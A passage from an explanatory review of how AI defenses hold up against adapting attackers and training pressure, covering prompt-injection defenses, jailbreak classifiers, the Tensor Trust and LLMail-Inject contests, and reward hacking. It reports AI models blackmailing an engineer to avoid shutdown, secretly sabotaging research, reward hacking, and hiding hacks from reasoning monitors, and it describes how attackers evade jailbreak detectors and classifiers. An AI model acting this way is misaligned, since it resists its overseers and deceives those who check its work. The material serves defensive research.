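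CAITLYN then wrote four new rules that passed all the checks, and attack success fell to between 38.5% and 39.5%. These rates appear to cover all 200 attacks, so they combine results on the 100 attacks that supplied examples for the new rules with results on the 100 new ones.

In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues introduced the nine families one at a time, let CAITLYN learn from some attacks in each, and tested it on 100 other attacks from the same families. The share it detected rose from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false positives. At least two new rules caught every test attack in the families they came from, so most of the remaining families must have gained little. When CAITLYN received examples from all nine families at once, it wrote no acceptable rules.

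The researchers then gave the attacker another turn, using the 113 attacks that CAITLYN had blocked on OpenClaw, one of the three agents. The attacker could read the four new rules and rewrite each attack up to five times, learning after each attempt only whether it had worked. In 50 cases, the rules matched text that the attacker couldn't change, because each rewrite had to keep the same target. Of the other 63 attacks, 38 got through. A real attacker might also have changed some of the targets, for example by using a new web address.

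CAITLYN updated once more and caught all 38 rewritten attacks, but the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. The experiment ended without another turn for the attacker. By default, CAITLYN writes rules at most ten times a day, at least an hour apart, so that attackers can't drive up its costs by flooding it with attacks. An attacker who needs no more than five attempts to rewrite an attack can adapt much faster.

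### Which side moved last

How well a defense appears to work depends heavily on whether the attacker or the defender had the last turn. In the KataGo experiments, with enough search, the defender nearly always beat the attacks it had just trained on, but a new attacker could then usually beat it. CAITLYN's perfect score against the 38 rewritten attacks came right after its own turn, and so did KataGo's 3% and 0% loss rates in May 2024. Peng and colleagues also stopped after the defender's turn. Nasr and colleagues stopped after the attacker's, so their results don't show how well the defenses would have worked after learning from the successful attacks.

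A longer series can show whether attacks are taking more compute to find. In the first of the nine KataGo rounds, the attacker took 238 GPU-days to reach a defender with 1,024 visits. In the ninth, it took 1,005 GPU-days to reach one with 512. Part of this increase comes from changes to the training, including a higher win rate required before the attacker could face more visits. Still, the increase suggests that the defender had become harder to beat, although the attacker kept winning. For CAITLYN, a similar series would show whether false positives keep rising with every update.

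Later rounds can also show that a defense only seemed secure. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their defenders once those defenders had at least 16 visits, which might have suggested that the defenders' training had worked. But the attacker from round nine beat all of these defenders, even at high visits, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had probably got stuck. Two of them had also trained for a relatively short time. More training would not necessarily have revealed the problem quickly, since the original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a way to win at high visits.

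## Experiments on training a model against its own observed misbehavior

A defense can be fitted to past failures even when nobody is attacking. Developers test a model, find that it sometimes cheats or sabotages its users, and train it on cases like those where it failed. The model then does better on the next test, but the misbehavior may continue in situations the test doesn't cover.

That might happen for three different reasons. The training may have generalized poorly, so that the model behaves as before in situations unlike its training examples. Training may have led to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and penalizing one shortcut may have left another that still works. Or the model may recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then.

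If poor generalization is to blame, misbehavior should become more common as situations differ more from the training examples, whether or not they look like tests. If the cause is a new shortcut, the shortcut should spread during training until developers remove its reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. To check whether test recognition is the cause, researchers can change only the signs that a scenario is artificial. They can also use *steering* to suppress the model's internal signals that it is in a test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

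### Honeypots, advice and stories

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to correct a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers used three *honeypots*, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. One gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, another to sabotage research, and the third to frame someone for a crime.

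They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar honeypots, using only transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation. This had surprisingly little effect. Training on answers that also discussed the model's values worked much better. The researchers obtained these answers by adding instructions to the prompts, then removed the instructions before training. Finally, they tried conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The table shows average misbehavior across the three honeypots. A token is a word or part of one.

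| Training data | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, temptation resisted | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The honeypot training did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader automated audit. The model trained on advice scored best in the audit's overall misbehavior category. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider honeypot training risky, because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude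 Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

The advice data worked only after Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved on 19% of honeypots, barely less than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the honeypot answers, so part of the advantage of the advice data may come from better answers rather than the different subject. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that training data should look as little like the test as possible.

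The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. These models started from a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, and then received a small amount of general chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. A 19% blackmail rate is still high, but the researchers expect more data to lower it further.

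Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame the misbehavior on gaps in the original safety training. Nearly all of that training was chats in which Claude had no tools, whereas in the honeypots it acted on its own. They think that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Adding tools to the safety training also made honeypot scores improve faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. Further reinforcement learning reduced misbehavior, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning had been rewarding blackmail.

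The experiments don't rule out that test recognition partly explains the honeypot results. Anthropic had trained the base models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their training data could not have included descriptions of it. But a model trained on tens of thousands of honeypots could learn to recognize them. Test recognition is less likely to explain the success of the advice data, which contains no staged temptations for the model.

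Kutasov and colleagues don't present these methods as a complete solution. Their tests cover a limited set of situations, so a model that passes all of them might still cause harm elsewhere. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training tasks encourage it.

### A penalty on what the model wrote

Training can also make misbehavior less visible. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this written reasoning. Google's analysis covered a small training run that was not part of any production model.

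*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention a smaller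 share of its hacks, though it didn't necessarily cause the increase in hacking.

Models can learn to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly, even when nobody penalizes talk of hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models did so after researchers added a penalty, not aimed at hacking, for drifting too far from the original model.

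Anthropic had a similar accident to Google's. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the system that assigned rewards, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) explains the underlying incentive. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra reward *g*, and a monitor catches the violation with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *c*. Training then favors breaking the rule whenever *g* > *qc*. With *g* = 10 and *c* = 50, it favors violations if the monitor catches fewer than one in five. A developer can raise the penalty, but training that makes violations harder to detect lowers *q* and can undo the benefit of a higher penalty.

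When the rate of detected cheating falls, models may be cheating less, or less of their cheating may be detected. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may have improved, but to find out, developers need to check the work itself and not only what the models write about it.

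### Counting exploits after a patch

When developers find a reward hack, they can also fix the scoring system that allowed it. In several recent experiments, researchers did this and then looked for other exploits.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that repaired written grading criteria after an adversarial model found answers that scored better than honest ones. When the adversary attacked the repaired criteria, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). Further repairs cut the exploits' average lead over honest answers from 0.43 to 0.01 on a normalized scale, but the honest answer still came out ahead on only 33% of the tasks.

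In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) told a coding agent to look for ways to get high scores on ten popular tests of AI agents without doing the tasks. It could exploit nearly every task in nine of the ten. After another agent patched the flaws, the original exploits almost never worked. But when the first agent searched again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half in only four of the tests.

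Those four kept the agent well separated from the program that graded it. After three rounds of patching, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and in two of them the searching agent found no exploits. In some of the others, the agent and the grader ran in the same process, and no small patch could fix that. Repeated patching can evidently work if the basic design is sound.

In both of these experiments, a model deliberately looked for exploits. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning leads a model to find exploits without being told to. They simulated 32 real sets of rules, such as airline ticket conditions, after removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. A Qwen model proposed strategies and received rewards for good outcomes. After each round, the system wrote a patch against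 every successful exploit, and strategies that violated a patch earned no reward.

The trained model rediscovered loopholes covered by 61% of the real amendments. When the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the simulations, scores peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Some of the later ones were old exploits adapted to the wording of the patches, so overly narrow patches explain part of the growth. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but did little to reduce the number the model eventually found.

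Training only partly explained this result. Given the same number of attempts but no training or feedback, the same model found loopholes covered by 54% of the amendments. In simulations with invented rules, training did no better than the best untrained search. The untrained model could already propose much of what reinforcement learning rewarded.

More encouragingly, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that a more secure test environment cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, with practically no change in how many tasks the models completed. But the models had already finished training, so they had no chance to adapt to the new environment.

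*Countdown-Code* (2026) did include training, with a penalty for detected hacking. The penalty reduced hacking on the training task and on other programming tests, where a small Qwen model's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. The researchers could check whether each solution was genuine, so they penalized the hacking itself, whereas Google accidentally penalized what the model wrote about its hacking.

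### An opponent who moves and a training process that moves

In some ways, reinforcement learning resembles an attacker who switches to whatever still works. In a simple model of it, if behavior *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of attempts and earns an average reward *r*ᵢ, its share changes in proportion to

*p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

where *r̄* is the average reward across all attempts.

Suppose a model works honestly in 90% of attempts, earning an average reward of 0.5. It uses a known exploit in 9% of attempts and an unknown one in 1%, and each exploit earns 1. The average reward across all attempts is 0.55, so honest work slowly becomes less common. If the developer makes the known exploit worthless, the average falls to 0.46, and honest work becomes more common. But relative to its current share, the unknown exploit now grows more than 13 times as fast as honest work. For a while, the developer sees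 more honest work and less of the known exploit, until the unknown exploit takes over.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model happens to try, so a behavior that never occurs can't grow, however highly it would be rewarded. *Countdown-Code* supports this with an experiment that removed all examples of hacking from the data used before reinforcement learning, after which hacking stayed near zero throughout. Developers have no comparable way to stop human attackers from thinking of a new method, since they can read about one or invent it.

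Developers also have more control over a training process than over an opponent. They wrote the reward, so they can change which behavior it rewards. They can inspect every attempt, return to an earlier copy of the model and train it again. In the Go experiments, by contrast, a new attacker could start training whenever the defender stopped. Outside attackers can likewise continue after a company releases a model and stops training it.

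The comparison with an attacker fits Kutasov and colleagues' main result least well. The blackmail occurred in situations that the original safety training had never covered, and nothing in their account suggests that training had pushed it there. Some prompt-injection defenses had a similar gap, because they had learned to ignore attacks only in the positions where their training examples put them. If anyone was adapting to the test, it was the developers, who tried many datasets and kept those that lowered the score. This selection could have misled them even if the model did nothing strategic, which is why the separate audit was important.

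A model that recognizes when it is being tested comes closest to a real opponent, but even it may not be planning to deceive anyone. Baum points out that a model can learn to follow safety rules only in contexts that resemble alignment training, if breaking them is rewarded elsewhere. Other models do seem to work against researchers on purpose. Anthropic found transcripts in which models secretly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. To distinguish a model that misses a harm from one that recognizes it and acts anyway, Anthropic's researchers look at what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behavior changes when they alter the scenario. They also read the model's written reasoning, but treat it with caution because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

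## Records of what human attackers do next

Training processes and automated search can imitate an attacker, but they can't show what people do when a method stops working. In the chatbot example, the fitted defense was the better choice only if fewer than about two thirds of the role-play attackers moved to another method. Measuring that share for real attackers would take records of the same people before and after a defense changes, and the most detailed public ones come from a game.

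### Waves of attacks in Tensor Trust

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which a language model guards each player's virtual bank account. The defender writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. An attacker, who sees none of these, submits text that the game inserts between the two instructions. If the model replies "access granted" and nothing else, the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance. Otherwise the defender earns a small reward.

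Players can also view a history of every attack against their account, including the attack's full text, the model's reply and the outcome. The designers wanted to help players repair their defenses, and they also expected players to copy successful attacks.

Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 successful attacks into 16 strategies and tracked the use of each over nine weeks. At first, most players asked or ordered the model to grant access. Later, many used a role-play that cast the model as a talking door. After that, many used a rare string of letters that GPT-3.5 handles strangely. Players picked up strategies from attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and combined them with other strategies.

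These waves may reflect players adapting to improved defenses, but players would also have switched to a better method if defenses had stayed the same. An old strategy could also have faded from a set of successful attacks because it stopped working, even if players kept trying it. A model update is an unlikely explanation, since the game used a single date-stamped version of GPT-3.5 at the time.

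### Repairs after a breach

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed a longer record of the same game, with 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 of these were attacks on other players, and the rest were tests that players ran on their own defenses or in a practice area. Of the attacks on other players, 7.9% succeeded.

Players often edit an attack before using it again, so the researchers grouped similar texts into families. They broke each text into overlapping runs of five characters and compared the resulting sets. The similarity of sets *A* and *B* is

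|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of runs the two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. A text joined the family whose first member it most resembled, provided the similarity was at least 0.6, and otherwise started a new family. This gave 121,226 families from 271,378 distinct texts. A research assistant who didn't know the study's questions judged that 98% of sampled pairs from the same family used the same technique. But the assistant also found a shared technique in 73% of pairs that fell just short of the threshold. These families are therefore narrower than attack families in the usual sense, and one technique can span several of them.

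The researchers counted a breach the first time a family tricked an account's model into granting access directly. The account's owner returned to the game within a week of only 27% of the 12,531 breaches. In 78% of those cases, the owner changed the defense within the week, nearly always by rewriting the instructions.

To see whether the changes helped, Chen and colleagues looked at later attacks from the family that had caused the breach. Because the family might be losing its effect everywhere, they compared its success rate against the changed account with its success rate against other defenders' accounts over the same periods. In the 203 breaches that allowed this comparison, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the changed account (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2). In a larger set of 218 breaches, it fell from 54% to 24% against the changed account and from 30% to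 28% against the others.

The figure may not hold for typical accounts, because owners chose when to change a defense and the 203 breaches involved unusually common attacks and unusually active players. But when owners made no change, later attacks from the same family still succeeded 55% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be just a lucky attack returning to its normal success rate.

The benefit was larger when later attacks more closely resembled the original. The relative drop was 47.4 points for exact repeats of the text, 37.8 points for families with a similarity threshold of 0.8, and 16.5 points for families with a threshold of 0.5. Each comparison uses a somewhat different set of breaches, and the margins of error of neighboring estimates overlap. Still, the trend is consistent with players fitting their repairs to the attack text they had seen, and it resembles the laboratory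 result that patches work best on the attacks that prompted them.

### Reusing an attack on someone else

A player who reads a successful attack to repair a defense can also reuse that attack on other players. Chen and colleagues measured how often players who received an attack used its text against someone else within a week.

Active players both receive and send more attacks, so comparing players with one another would be misleading. The researchers instead compared texts for the same player at the same moment, matching each text the player received with up to five others that had circulated in the previous 24 hours among accounts with similar balances and the same model. The player had never used these other texts and did not receive them in the following two weeks.

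Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defense, compared with 0.03% of the matched texts. They reused only 0.7% of attacks that had failed and 1.0% of near-misses, where the model began with "access granted" but kept talking, which the game scored as a failure.

The gap between successful attacks and matched texts stayed at 8.8 points or more after the researchers accounted for each text's popularity and for differences between the texts themselves. Some players might have known their attackers and learned the texts outside the game. If so, they should also have picked up other texts from the same attackers, but they used those no more often than the matched ones. The study can't rule out every explanation of this kind, because nobody assigned the attacks at random. The data also don't show whether a player opened the history.

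Most of the copying came from people who were already attacking. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six used a received text in their first attack. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, a successful attack was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be reused than a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 percentage points.

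Copied texts, which the attacker had received before first using them, worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that nobody had used before. Copied texts made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of the 18,817 successful hijacks. New texts still produced more successes, 48.1% of the total, because players tried so many of them.

In about a third of cases, players used the copied attack against the person who had sent it, and in the rest they used it only on third parties. A repair protects only one of the many accounts that the copied text can threaten. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attack history could describe the technique without reproducing the text, or withhold the text until the owner has changed the defense. They haven't tested either idea, and a vaguer description might slow repairs. Disclosure programs for commercial models involve a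 similar tradeoff.

An attack that beats a well-defended model may be especially likely to work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks on the weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

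### Whether attackers switched is still unknown

Chen and colleagues counted later attacks from the same family, regardless of who sent them. They did not follow individual attackers from one attempt to the next, so they did not measure whether attackers moved to another family or account after a defense changed.

Of 2,688 breaches that led to a changed defense within a week, 1,243 (46%) were followed by at least one more attack from the same family after the change. Those attackers may not have known about the change, because defenses were hidden. In the other 54%, attackers may have switched methods, picked another account or lost interest.

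Some evidence suggests that players sought out weak targets. Soon after the game's release, Toyer and colleagues noticed that top-ranked players were reusing attacks against low-ranked accounts with weak defenses. The designers then restricted attacks on lower-ranked accounts, for example by banning vowels. This shows a preference for easy targets, but it doesn't show that a stronger defense on one account sent attackers to another.

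The data could support a better test because they include the time of every attack and a number identifying each player. Researchers could compare what attackers did after meeting a changed defense with what they did after meeting an unchanged one.

Even then, the answer might not apply to crime. Tensor Trust players lost almost nothing when an attempt failed and didn't risk a ban, so they had little reason to stop. They were also playing for virtual money, so they had less reason than a fraudster to spend weeks learning a new method. The models date from 2023, when simple tricks often worked.

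### How quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date

A detector can lose accuracy as popular attacks change, even if nobody studies that detector. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this decay with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations with a chatbot, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from the forum posts that Shen and colleagues collected.

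The other 3,000 are partly simulated. They come from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreak prompts. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts, some by total votes and others by how fast they were gaining votes. The first rule represented newcomers who use well-known prompts, and the second represented experienced users who follow the latest trends. Only 76 different prompts from the site met the criteria, and the researchers paired each sampled copy with a different harmful request.

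A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then tried *self-training*, in which a detector is trained on its own labels. People label the first month of prompts. The current detector then labels each week's new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The system adds these prompts to the training data, treating every label as correct, and trains a new detector for the following week.

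The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period at a given false positive rate.

| Data labeled at the start | False positive rate | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One month | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

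With a month of labeled data and a false positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, as much as human labels did. It worked because each week's jailbreaks resembled earlier ones enough for the existing detector to label them correctly. With only a week of labeled data, the detector made more mistakes and then learned from them, so at a false positive rate of 1% it did no better than a detector that was never updated. An attempt to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about also removed the benefit.

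The jailbreaks may appear to change slowly partly because of how the researchers built the data. Vote totals accumulate, so a popular old jailbreak could keep appearing in the daily samples after people had stopped using it. Real attackers may have switched to new jailbreaks faster than the data suggests.

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. The people who wrote these prompts were trying to get past the safeguards in chatbots like ChatGPT, and the detector didn't exist yet. The rise to 5.5% therefore reflects ordinary changes in fashion and technique. Deliberate evasion of the detector could be a particular problem for self-training, because if an attacker found a jailbreak that the detector classified as harmless, the system would add it to the training data labeled as harmless.

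### A separate monitor for new kinds of jailbreak

Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to find jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. It starts when the chatbot gives a harmful answer. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, and the system puts ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, into that text. If the new answers cover at least five types of harm, the system classifies the text as a universal jailbreak.

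The monitor needs no training on past attacks because it tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts.

The monitor did less well than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks but much better on unfamiliar ones. The researchers tried two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from the data. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. The monitor can act only after the chatbot has answered, and by design it misses prompts that work for just one request. Piet and colleagues therefore see it mainly as a way to alert human analysts, who could add new kinds of attack to the detector's training data.

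### Attackers who knew what had changed

A more recent contest, organized mainly by Microsoft researchers, comes closer to recording deliberate adaptation. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) asked people to write emails that would make a simulated office assistant send a message without its user's permission. Participants knew in general how the defenses worked, and after each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

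The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The organizers then strengthened the defenses where they had failed and blocked first-phase attacks along with close paraphrases of them. A second phase followed in March and April.

Afterward, the researchers ran several detectors on all the emails that had made the assistant use its email tool, whether or not a defense had caught them at the time.

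| Detector | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The original text classifier's detection rate was 18 percentage points lower on the second-phase attacks. This is a much larger drop than Piet and colleagues found over nine months, though the attacks and detectors differ too much for a close comparison. The organizers had forced some of the change by blocking the old attacks, and many of the second-phase participants were new. The second-phase attacks also had to work on an assistant with stronger instructions.

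TaskTracker, by contrast, caught more of the second-phase attacks. It measures how a model's internal activity changes when the model reads the email, so more natural wording doesn't necessarily help an attacker evade it. An attack that gets better at evading one detector may become easier for another to catch.

Evading detection also seems to have made attacks less effective. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails that a defense detected made the assistant use its email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Part of the gap probably comes from harmless emails that participants sent to see how the defenses would react.

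Persistence mattered a great deal. Teams that eventually succeeded first failed an average of 89 times against the text classifier, 159 times against TaskTracker and 506 times against the language-model judge. These averages exclude teams that gave up, so they understate how hard the defenses were to beat.

In the second phase, nobody beat all the defenses together when the assistant used GPT-4o-mini. In one of the first-phase scenarios, about a sixth of the teams that tried had done so. The organizers had changed many things at once, and the second phase drew only a quarter as many attempts, so it's unclear which changes helped. The combined defenses were also too strict for everyday use, since with the contest's settings the detectors together flagged 10% of a sample of real office emails.

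### Logs from outside games and contests

Ordinary chatbot use looks calmer than contests, which attract people who want to attack and offer them prizes. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, studied more than two million conversations. In the one large collection with useful dates, users' messages became neither more toxic nor more complex over time. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to a model update. They argue that these results contradict the idea of an escalating arms race.

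That conclusion depends on a loose definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automated filter rates both the user's message and the reply as toxic. An exchange of insults would count, while a polite and successful request for dangerous instructions might not. Attackers can also change their methods without writing more complicated prompts, as they did in Tensor Trust by using a new role-play or an odd string of letters.

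Attackers may also avoid safeguards instead of trying to defeat them. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put four decoy servers online that imitated Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. Over 84 days ending in September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions, mostly automated checks of what the servers were and which models they offered. Only 19 prompts tested whether a model would answer a plainly harmful request, such as how to make an illegal drug.

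By contrast, visitors made 501 requests to download models that somebody had altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Someone with such a model doesn't need a jailbreak, and a chatbot company would see only that the person had stopped trying. These numbers are weak evidence of how common this is, since all the download requests of any kind came from just 45 internet addresses. The decoys also ran no model and gave simple prepared replies, so visitors had little reason to stay and attempt harder attacks.

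Prompt injections on public web pages are another record of what attackers do. Google searched a web archive for them and found that most matches were harmless, often in research papers and articles about prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google's count of malicious examples rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that attackers share tools. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

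The rise could reflect growing interest in AI agents as easily as a response to any defense. Google's search also left out social media and could count only the injections it recognized. An attacker who finds a better disguise drops out of that count, so a successful adaptation can look like a decline in attacks. The Tensor Trust game, by contrast, scored every attempt, so attackers who changed methods stayed in its record.

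## How deployed jailbreak classifiers and patches have fared

Companies that run chatbots retrain their filters and block jailbreak techniques that people report. Anthropic has described several such changes in detail, including one that followed an order from the US government. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in favorable results.

### Filters trained from written rules

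*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers build jailbreak filters from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of each kind, and other programs translate them, reword them or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train two classifiers on the results. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway.

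This defense is only partly fitted to past attacks. The rules describe what the model should withhold, regardless of how someone asks for it, but many of the disguised requests in the training data are based on jailbreaks already in circulation.

In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The researchers had kept the tested techniques out of the training data, so the classifiers could evidently block some unfamiliar techniques. However, the 86% figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded any prompt that failed against a model without safety training. They also tuned the classifiers' thresholds on their jailbreak collection, which apparently included the prompts in this test.

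The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. Refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased compute use by 23.7%.

Before that, Anthropic had paid people to attack a stricter prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate. They submitted 113 reports. None showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, although nine showed it answering more than six.

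The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to use. Many of the best reports also succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the filters, for example by asking a milder question or by getting such a long answer that it happened to match the grader's checklist. A software error also let participants read up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had detected harmful content, which testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

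### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week and invited the public to attack it. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions about chemical weapons in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

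Participants had two advantages over real criminals. A grading program told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers and retrained them on what it learned.

Participants broke the new version, which Anthropic had made less strict. The questions, the participants and the feedback had also changed between the two tests, so the results don't show how much the lower refusal rate weakened the protection.

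### The successor system

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer text so that the input classifier didn't detect it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which didn't have access to the request, couldn't recognize the answer as harmful.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but required 50% more computation. They then added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, a *linear probe* does the first check by calculating a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The model already produces this activity while writing the answer, so the probe adds almost no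 computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. To get past both, an attacker has to find text that looks harmless and also produces harmless-looking activity inside the model.

The table shows how the four systems performed against human testers. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

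| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

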